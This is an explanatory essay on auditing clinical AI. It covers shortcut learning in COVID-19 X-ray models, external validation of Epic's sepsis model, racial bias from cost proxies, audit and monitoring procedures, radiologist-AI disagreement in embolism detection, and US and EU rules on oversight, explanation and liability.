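Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect the disease using only a few chest X-rays. If every X-ray of a COVID-19 patient comes from one collection and every other X-ray comes from another, a network can get them all right by recognising the collection, a danger the Allen School (2021) describes as "worst-case confounding".

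DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) checked whether this had happened in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They built a model typical of dozens of published ones, varied it to make hundreds more, and tested them on new datasets, where performance dropped, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. To find out why, they used heat maps and images altered by a generator, the method DeGrave later used on moles. According to Abgrall and colleagues, some models responded to the letter "R" beside the patient's right side or to the patient's position. Few patients can have been harmed, since DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*.

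The preprint of the COVID-19 study (2020) warns that a shortcut may work just as well at the next hospital, in which case an outside test will not expose it.

A model that predicted deaths in intensive care probably had faults that no single doctor could see. Deasy, Liò and Ercole described it in *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (2019). They gave a network everything that staff at a Boston hospital had charted, 13,233 kinds of entry, without selecting any by hand. With 48 hours of data, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for an older severity score. The researchers used weights that the network had learned for each entry to rank the entries by importance. A visit by the priest, instructions about resuscitation, and the naming of a relative to give consent were among the entries that pointed most strongly to death.

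Entries such as a priest's visit often mean that people at the bedside already expect the patient to die. Priests visit dying patients in other hospitals too, so the model might have passed a test at another hospital. The problem showed up in the ranked list of entries. Deasy and colleagues report this as a limitation of their research model and suggest that a clinician could ignore such entries and consider the next ones on the list. That would help the clinician read the list, but the priest's visit would still affect the score. Abgrall and colleagues point out that if a hospital changed its visiting rules, the predictions could become wrong even though patients were just as ill as before.

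To measure how much a system adds to what staff already suspect, an auditor can leave out every score computed after staff acted on that suspicion. This check made a large difference for a model in use at hundreds of American hospitals.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, an electronic records vendor, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

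Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team found 0.63. According to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. About 6,900 stays therefore had an alert, and 843 of them involved sepsis, so the positive predictive value was about 12%.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that such a model predicts the sepsis clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. His team used a definition closer to that of the public health authorities and removed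 scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh says Epic's definition isn't the one that matters to patients, though he doesn't think its analysis was wrong.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of several hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common.

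Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version sent alerts while the old version kept computing scores without sending any. The new version performed better at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. To compare the sites, the researchers chose the threshold at each site that would catch 60% of the cases.

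| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer alerts but missed more than 40% of its cases. The table also shows why a hospital can't judge its alerts by the AUROC. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but because sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon, a smaller share of its alerts were true.

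The accuracy figures also exclude some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on a score from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, the study excluded 30% of the encounters with sepsis for this reason, so these patients had no reliable score before they met the definition of sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

### A wrong target and a hidden group

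The billing codes show that a system can predict its target well even when the target is the wrong one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found another example, described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be.

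Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $7,000 because the second patient has trouble getting appointments. An accurate cost model will rank the second patient lower, and a larger test of its cost predictions will only confirm that it is accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore counted the chronic illnesses of Black and White patients who had the same score from the software, and found that the Black patients were sicker. Health systems had been spending less on Black patients with the same level of illness, and the software had learned this pattern. Finding the error required a measure of health that the software had not been trained to predict.

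A system that works well on average can also work badly for a small group, like the patients with unusual symptoms in the example of the 90% guarantee. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found such a weakness in 2022 when they audited a network that had outperformed radiologists at detecting hip fractures in a comparison. They went through its errors and found that it failed more often on abnormal bones, such as those enlarged and misshapen by Paget's disease. They also found that the alert threshold from the original hospital didn't carry over to another.

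Sometimes the hidden group contains the patients who most need the system. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it with a chest drain. Zech and colleagues mention that in the NIH collection, many X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a drain. A network trained on these X-rays may learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients. An auditor can test for this by measuring sensitivity separately for patients with and without a drain.

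### How to run an audit

In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed a general procedure called the medical algorithmic audit. It builds on failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists in advance how each part of a process could fail and how serious the consequences would be. This method came from the aerospace and car industries, and healthcare has used it since the early 1990s (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*).

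A hospital that wants to buy a program for detecting hip fractures could proceed as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. **State the claim.** "The program is accurate" can't be tested. "It flags at least 95% of hip fractures on X-rays of adults in our emergency department, and at most 10% of X-rays without a fracture" can. The team also decides what counts as a fracture. It might require a radiologist's reading, plus a CT or MRI scan in doubtful cases. It then lists the likely ways to fail, such as a missed fracture in a patient who goes home and falls again.

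2. **Run the program silently on local patients.** It computes a result for every new X-ray, but doctors don't see it. This can't harm anyone, and nobody's treatment changes because of an alert. It also shows whether the program receives its inputs in time, which a test on old records can't do. With 200 fractures and a sensitivity of 95%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

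3. **Break the results down.** The team computes sensitivity and false alarms separately by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner, department and time of day. If it tests 40 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about two will look bad by chance. It should therefore treat a bad result as a lead and check it on new patients. A group with only eight fractures can't be cleared either, even if the program found all eight.

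4. **Read the errors.** Clinicians look at every missed fracture and a sample of the false alarms, and write down what the images have in common. The database may have no column for deformed bones or reversed colours, so no breakdown would have found them.

5. **Stress the inputs.** The team changes something that has no bearing on the disease and runs the program again. It can cover the left-right marker, change the contrast or crop the edges, or use altered images like those in the mole study. For a model that reads records, it can delay a blood test by six hours or delete the fact that a doctor ordered a culture. A large change in the output reveals what the program depends on.

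6. **Decide in advance when to stop.** The team writes down which results would lead it to switch the program off, and who has the authority to do so. After a year of use, people will find it harder to agree on this.

*SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan with a review every quarter and a new validation if the share of patients with the disease shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. These limits are clear, but the AUROC can't reveal poor calibration, and it can stay high when the model relies on a shortcut. The quarterly review also covers calibration, which would help detect the first problem, and separate AUROCs for subgroups.

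Silent tests seem to be rare in published research. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of articles, notes that most of them did not reach a silent test or a prospective trial, and describes this as typical of the wider literature.

### After the launch

A system that passes an audit may fail later because its patients or data change. Abdelqader and colleagues list new coding habits, laboratory equipment, patient populations and medical practices as causes of these changes, known as dataset shift. For example, models built before the COVID-19 pandemic behaved unpredictably once it began.

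The quickest check is to watch the AI's inputs and the number of alerts it produces. If the average potassium value jumps on the day the laboratory installs a new machine, someone can investigate that afternoon, without waiting to learn which patients fell ill. But this check only shows whether the data have changed. The AI's accuracy may stay the same when the inputs change, and it may drop while they look normal.

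To measure accuracy, the hospital needs to know patients' outcomes, which may come late or not at all, especially for patients without an alert. The hospital can test a random sample of those patients. If it tests 300 and finds no disease, it can be 95% confident that the rate among all such patients is below 1%. Testing that many people is reasonable with an ultrasound but not with a procedure that has serious risks.

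### When good treatment looks like bad prediction

Successful treatment can make a correct forecast look too high, and it also makes alerts look less accurate than they are. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts by treating patients early, which prevents 15 of those illnesses. Only 25 patients fall ill, so the measured positive predictive value is 25%, although the true value is 40%. If the hospital had set a minimum of 30%, it would switch the system off even though the alerts had kept 15 people well.

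Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. The simulated model never got worse, but its measured accuracy fell as doctors acted on more alerts and as treatment became more effective. When alerts raised the share of treated patients by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and measured positive predictive value by about 65%.

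Their preprint proposes a correction. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{true PPV} = \text{measured PPV} + \frac{\text{share of all patients saved by the alerts}}{\text{share of all patients flagged}}$$

where PPV is the positive predictive value. If the 100 flagged patients are among 1,000 in total, the alerts saved 1.5% of all patients and flagged 10%, so the true value is 0.25 + 0.015 / 0.10 = 0.40. Sensitivity needs correcting too. If 20 of the 900 patients without an alert also fall ill, the system seems to have caught 25 of 45 cases, or 56%. It really caught 40 of 60, or 67%.

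The hospital can't directly count the 15 people whom the alerts saved, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. It has to estimate the number from similar patients whom doctors did not treat, and these patients may differ in ways that the records don't show. If the estimate is 5 instead of 15, the corrected value is 30%. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a sepsis model that computes a new score every 15 minutes.

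A simpler solution is to withhold the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and see how many fall ill. Ansari and colleagues point out that this may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the system. Among patients without an alert, the share who stay well needs no correction, provided the system affects treatment only through its alerts. In the example, 880 of the 900 patients without an alert stay well whether or not treatment succeeds for the patients with one. A hospital can therefore track this share over time, though it does not measure false alarms.

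The bias can also go the other way. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may lead a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the sites had used sepsis alerts before and the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change.

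### Who checks, and who can afford to

Most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, according to Abdelqader and colleagues. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey by Nong and colleagues, say that health systems also commonly introduce prediction tools without first validating them internally.

Only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the FDA came with a manufacturer's plan for monitoring after launch, according to a study by Dolin and colleagues cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. Regulators may demand more in the coming years, such as annual reports, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes revalidating devices at growing intervals to catch unstable ones early. It would add monitoring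 based on patients' outcomes for devices whose outputs are unpredictable by design.

In voluntary guidance published in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, asked hospitals to monitor the quality of their AI tools and encouraged them to report safety problems confidentially. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that lets departments compare their AI tools' results with those of other departments. Radiology suits this approach because a radiologist usually reports on each image within hours, though a radiologist who has seen the AI's result may repeat its mistake.

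The FDA's database of device incidents, MAUDE, is a poor substitute for an audit. In 2025, Babic and colleagues analysed its reports on AI devices and concluded that the system was not sufficient to assess the devices' safety and effectiveness. People can only report incidents they notice. A doctor may report a program that crashes or marks the wrong patient's scan, but if a program misses 12% of cases instead of 8%, she has no incident to report because each missed case looks like an ordinary diagnostic error.

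Audits are hardest for small hospitals. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists costs, data infrastructure and technical expertise as obstacles in poorer regions. Much of the work also takes the same time whatever the size of the hospital. Reviewing 300 charts at 15 minutes each takes a clinician 75 hours, and that covers only one AI system. A large hospital can spread this work over many more patients and is more likely to employ a statistician.

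Even with enough money, a small hospital may have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose it treats 100 cases of sepsis a year, and a model catches 60 of them. The model's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. MetroHealth, with 1,850 cases, could narrow that range to between 58% and 62%, but the small hospital would need more than 18 years to collect as many cases. For a group that makes up a tenth of the small hospital's patients, a year's results would be consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 30% to 90%.

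Hospitals can pool their results to get a larger sample, and a regional centre could analyse them. But alert thresholds for the same model ranged from 14 to 37 in the sepsis study, so each hospital would still have to choose its own threshold and check it on its own patients.

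## What happens when doctor, patient and system disagree?

An audit requires patients whose true diagnosis is known. In daily practice, often the only sign of an error is that the doctor and the AI give different answers, and someone has to decide what to do before anyone knows which answer is right.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) recorded such disagreements at eight sites of a large academic health system. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, which 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. From August 2019, the sites introduced a program that looks for clots. When it finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map over the key image. Otherwise it shows a grey marker, and the scan keeps its place.

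The program's results are available for 53,880 of the scans:

| | Radiologist: clot | Radiologist: no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI: clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI: no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 3.3% of the scans, or about 1,780. The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones, but the gap may only reflect how rare clots are. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 100 show a clot, and a program finds 90 of those clots but wrongly flags 18 other scans. A perfect radiologist who never saw the program's results would agree with 90 of its 108 positive results (83%) and 882 of its 892 negative ones (99%).

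### From 30% rejected to 12%

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the program was usually right. They may also have stopped looking as hard, which would be automation bias of the kind that the laboratory experiments found. The record would look the same in both cases, as these invented numbers for 100 positive results show:

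| | Real clots among the 100 | Rejected in year 1 | Rejected in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 88 | 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | 12 false alarms |
| Automation bias | 70 | 30 false alarms | 12 false alarms |

In the first row, radiologists stop missing 18 clots. In the second, they start accepting 18 false alarms, and those patients may get blood thinners they don't need. To tell the two apart, experts would have to reread a sample of flagged scans from both years without knowing the year, the program's result or the first radiologist's opinion. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report no such rereading. As a third explanation, they suggest that hospitals reward agreement with the AI because it protects them against missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

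Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others hardly any. Part of this variation must be due to chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and saw about seven positive results a year. If every radiologist had a 12% chance of rejecting each positive result, about four in ten of those who saw seven in a year would reject none. Female radiologists rejected 11.6% and male radiologists 18.0%. This difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many groups.

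The number of rejections also doesn't measure how carefully a radiologist looked. The software logged how often each radiologist moved the pointer over the AI's key image. Those who did this for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI most often, in 91% of cases. Agreement was 81% both for those who did it for 8% of alerts and for those who did it for 45%. The researchers think the 8% group mostly ignored the alerts, while the 45% group examined them and found reasons to reject them.

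### Why the second scan doesn't show who was right

Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with AI, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. The paper's percentages imply that the radiologist and the AI had disagreed on the first scan for only 74 of these patients. The radiologist alone had diagnosed a clot in 48 of them, and the AI alone in the other 26.

On the second scan, neither the radiologist nor the AI saw a clot in 26 of the 48. The first radiologist may still have been right, because her diagnosis would normally have led to treatment with blood thinners, which stop a clot from growing while the body breaks it down. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot on the first scan, they both saw one on only 36% of the second scans.

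The results for the 26 patients whose alerts radiologists had rejected are also hard to interpret. In eight, the radiologist and the system both found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may have missed it the first time, or it may have formed since. Another 17 had no clot, so the alert may have been false, or a small clot may have dissolved without treatment. Only 7% of all disputed patients had a second scan within the month, presumably those whose doctors were still concerned.

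Death rates don't help either. The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI to 5.1% with it, more than chance would explain, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. But the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the rise in deaths may have had nothing to do with the program.

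### Five ways to settle a dispute

Since later outcomes are so ambiguous, staff have to plan how to resolve a disagreement when it arises and record what they will need.

| Step | What it can show | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Whether another expert sees the finding | Both opinions, and what the second reader knew beforehand |
| Further test | Whether the patient has the disease now | The result, the time, and any treatment already given |
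| Follow-up | Whether the disease appears later | Treatment, symptoms, the date of the next check and who is responsible for it |
| Report to the vendor | Whether the software malfunctioned | Software version, the data it received, its score and the alert threshold |
| Suspension of the tool | Nothing about this patient, but it protects the next ones | Who decided and why, and which patients got results from the suspect version |

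A second reader adds little work. In the embolism study, disputed scans came to about one a day across all eight sites. The second radiologist should read the scan before learning what the first one or the AI concluded. Mixing in some undisputed scans helps keep her from knowing which ones are disputed. For an ECG alert like EchoNext's, an ultrasound is more useful than a second cardiologist's opinion.

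A further test is most informative before treatment starts, but the doctor can't always wait. If she gives blood thinners and repeats the scan a week later, a clear scan won't settle whether there was a clot before treatment. The record should therefore include the time of the first dose as well as the scan result. Follow-up is also less informative once treatment has started, and it is only safe if the patient can wait and knows which symptoms should bring her back.

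A hospital that reports a disputed result to the vendor must save the data exactly as the program received them. If the laboratory corrects a potassium value at noon, nobody can reproduce the morning's alert from the corrected record. One disputed result seldom proves a fault, but the vendor may have had similar reports from other hospitals. The vendor also has a commercial interest in whether the program is found to be at fault, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the evidence.

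One dispute rarely justifies suspending the tool, because patients would also lose its correct alerts. A cluster of similar disputes is a better reason, and could trigger an audit. If the hospital switches the tool off, it also has to follow up with the patients whose results may have been wrong. It can do this only if it recorded which software version produced each result.

The unusually detailed logs in the embolism study recorded when the radiologist opened the scan, when she began and signed her report, and how long she spent on the alert. But the researchers don't describe a field where she could explain why she rejected an alert. Such a field would have let them sort the roughly 940 rejected alerts into categories such as blurring from the patient's breathing, old clots and false alarms. They also didn't have her opinion from before the alert. She may already have formed one, because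 the typical radiologist received nearly all her alerts after opening the scan.

### What a patient might contest

Patients can disagree too, sometimes with the doctor and the AI at once. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that a bare right to say "I disagree" is worthless, and that patients need enough information to dispute a diagnosis effectively. They identify four things a patient should be able to contest, and derive 13 pieces of information from them:

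- **The use of her data.** She needs to know what types of data the system used and where they came from. Records can be out of date or wrong, and some of the data may be private.
- **Bias.** She needs to know which data the developers trained the system on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias it has had. If this suggests a problem, she should be able to have her own case investigated, for instance by running the system again with suitably altered data.
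- **Performance.** She needs to know how accurate the system is and how anyone measured this. She also needs the main indicators behind her diagnosis, the alternatives with their probabilities, and the changes that would lead to a new assessment.
- **The division of labour.** She needs to know what the AI did, what the health professionals did, and who is legally responsible.

A patient is often the best person to check the data. In the invented emergency case, the woman herself knew that her hip operation had never taken place. She is less likely to judge an accuracy study well, but she could give the information to another doctor who can.

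Ploug and Holm would require hospitals to tell every patient only that an AI gave advice and the doctor used it. They expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation and not need all 13 items. They also say that their demands are weaker than some definitions of explainability and don't reduce a system's accuracy. That is convincing for most of the list, since a hospital can state where the training data came from without understanding the model's weights. The main indicators behind a diagnosis are harder to provide, because for a system with 5,000 inputs the hospital would probably have to use a list of feature scores, with all the weaknesses of such lists. The conditions for a new assessment are more useful to a patient, because "we will reconsider if the scan is clear" gives her something definite to ask for.

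Their later book chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), raises the number of items to 14. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. Holm's slides (2024) add a right to a second opinion and a right to refuse AI altogether. In a hospital like those in the embolism study, refusing could mean a longer wait, because the program can't move a scan to the front of the queue without examining it.

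### A doctor's review or the FDA's

In the United States, whether a doctor can check a recommendation affects how the law treats the software. A 2016 act of Congress excludes some decision-support programs from the definition of a medical device, which frees them from FDA oversight. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains the four conditions a program must meet. It must not process medical images, signals or patterns such as an ECG trace. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians use in caring for patients, and support a health professional's judgement rather than direct it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

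Opaque software is allowed, but it fails the last condition and so counts as a device, which means its developer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. When a program isn't a device, the doctor's review takes the place of the FDA's. Programs that read X-rays or ECGs are devices either way, so the condition matters most for software that works from the written record.

The FDA recommends that developers meet this test by describing the program's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies in plain language. The program should also show the facts that matter for the patient and point out missing or unexpected values. In one of the guidance's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Doctors have time to think about its advice, but the program fails the test and is therefore a device because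 they don't learn exactly which information it uses, how the developers kept training and test data apart, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

Urgent decisions fail the condition too, since a doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. Under the guidance, software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm is a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the rule on time-critical decisions from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't explained which ones qualify.

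The new guidance is more lenient about programs that offer a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This can apply to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would still be subject to oversight if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

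Under the guidance, which is not binding, developers should explain how the program's logic applied to the patient. But the guidance includes no test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model or accounts for most of the score, a gap that matters for predictions based on thousands of data points.

### A disclosure rule, and its repeal

Many predictive tools reach doctors as part of the hospital's electronic record system. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies those systems. In 2023, ONC required developers of certified software to give users information about their predictive tools. According to Healthcare Dive, this included how to use a tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it.

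ONC has now withdrawn most of this. It published the final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on October 28. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, with some parts following on January 1. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), developers no longer have to supply the standard set of facts about a decision-support tool, called "source attributes", or meet the risk management requirements for predictive tools. ONC dropped these requirements even though it scaled back its original plan, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed.

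Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives the agency's reasons at the proposal stage as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. A hospital choosing a system, or investigating a disputed alert, needs to know who was in the training data and how the developer tested the model, though few doctors may read such descriptions between patients. Ploug and Holm want patients to be able to get these facts too.

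National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check which duties they still have under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and any FDA requirements that apply. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, though small hospitals have less bargaining power than large chains.

### Oversight and explanation in the EU

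The EU's AI Act instead classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most diagnostic software. Article 14 then requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, as the physicians with 20 hours of AI training showed.

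These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices. The new date is December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but only for systems in Annex III. A program that marks clots on CT scans is high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III, so patients have no right under this article to learn why it found no clot. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a patient could have a right to learn why one gave her low priority.

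The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may fill part of the gap. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such decisions, the person usually has the right to demand human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". If a radiologist reads every scan and makes the diagnosis herself, the decision isn't solely automated. But the article could well apply when the AI handles every X-ray it can classify with high confidence and passes only the doubtful ones to a physician, as in one arrangement from the study of lung failure.

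A doctor's signature may not always be enough to keep a diagnosis from counting as an automated decision under EU law. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient's lawyer could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors almost never depart from the system's output, and a log of overrides with good reasons would help the hospital respond. In 2025 the court added, in another credit case, that the person is entitled to an intelligible account of how her data led to the result, and that a complex formula doesn't qualify. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough. That is close to what Ploug and Holm want patients to know about a new assessment.

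### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the American bodies that license and discipline doctors. Under its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The policy requires them to interpret the output and justify their decisions, even when they can't explain exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation.

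There are good reasons to hold the physician responsible. The physician sees the patient and can order another test, and the patient can hold the physician to account. If responsibility ended where the software became hard to understand, vendors and hospitals would have a reason to prefer opaque systems.

Ashoo objects that the policy assumes doctors can check the AI's answers, which they may be unable to do. Fully verifying a written answer can mean redoing the work, and there can be a lot to verify. He cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models, in which the evidence supported only 60–65% of what the models wrote.

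The objection is stronger for some errors than for others. A doctor can discover a cancelled operation by asking the patient, but she can't tell, the morning after a software update, that it has made the program less accurate. Medical boards decide about licences, and courts decide about compensation. In a negligence case, courts generally ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. By that standard, it would be hard to blame her for an error caused by the update.

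Making doctors responsible can also distort their decisions. If a radiologist rejects an alert and the patient dies of a clot, the record contains the alert and her signature. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient takes blood thinners, the next scan is clear, and everyone may think the treatment worked. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to accept doubtful alerts. This is the third explanation for the falling rejection rate in the embolism study. She may also be reluctant to record an honest reason such as "not sure, but looks like blurring", although the hospital needs such notes to find faults in the program.

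The EU is making it easier to sue the manufacturer. Its 2024 directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume that the software was defective if an injured patient shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove it. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

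## If a system is well tested, does anyone need to understand it?

A presumption of defect may help an injured patient in court, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether to act on an output she can't recompute. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023), Sune Holm (not the Holm who wrote with Ploug) describes two answers to her problem. On the "Validation View", she may use the output if the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices have to pass. On the "Explanation View", she also needs to know why the system produced it. Two more radical answers are to keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions, or to let the system make some of those decisions without a doctor.

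### Aspirin worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. Even a plausible theory can be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing chest wall muscle along with the breast, because they expected that taking out more tissue would keep the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that removing the extra tissue did not help prevent recurrence. People who think testing is enough conclude that in medicine, evidence that something works is often more dependable than an explanation of why it works.

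The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support this position with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, staff are justified in believing today's dose is right even if nobody can follow the calculation. The evidence for reliability comes from comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results aren't an artefact of the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

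*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning in many sciences. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Durán's later list of evidence includes a system's acceptance by different communities. Acceptance seems weak evidence on its own, since hundreds of hospitals had accepted Epic's first sepsis model before the Michigan team found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

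Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation only moves the problem. If a second program draws a heat map to explain the first, the doctor has to trust the second program, which she can't check either.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the failures of explanation methods. As long as no method is good enough for decisions about individual patients, the paper favors rigorous testing on internal and external data and warns against requiring explanations. Marzyeh Ghassemi also contributed to the 2026 position paper by Afroogh and colleagues, which proposes that experts certify systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

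Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that a system can be reliable at one time and place and unreliable at another. They imagine a model that has correctly learned that cancers are more dangerous in a postal district with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still rates tumours there as more dangerous than they are, so some patients have unnecessary surgery. Nobody notices, because a patient who has lost a harmless tumour looks like one who has been cured. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

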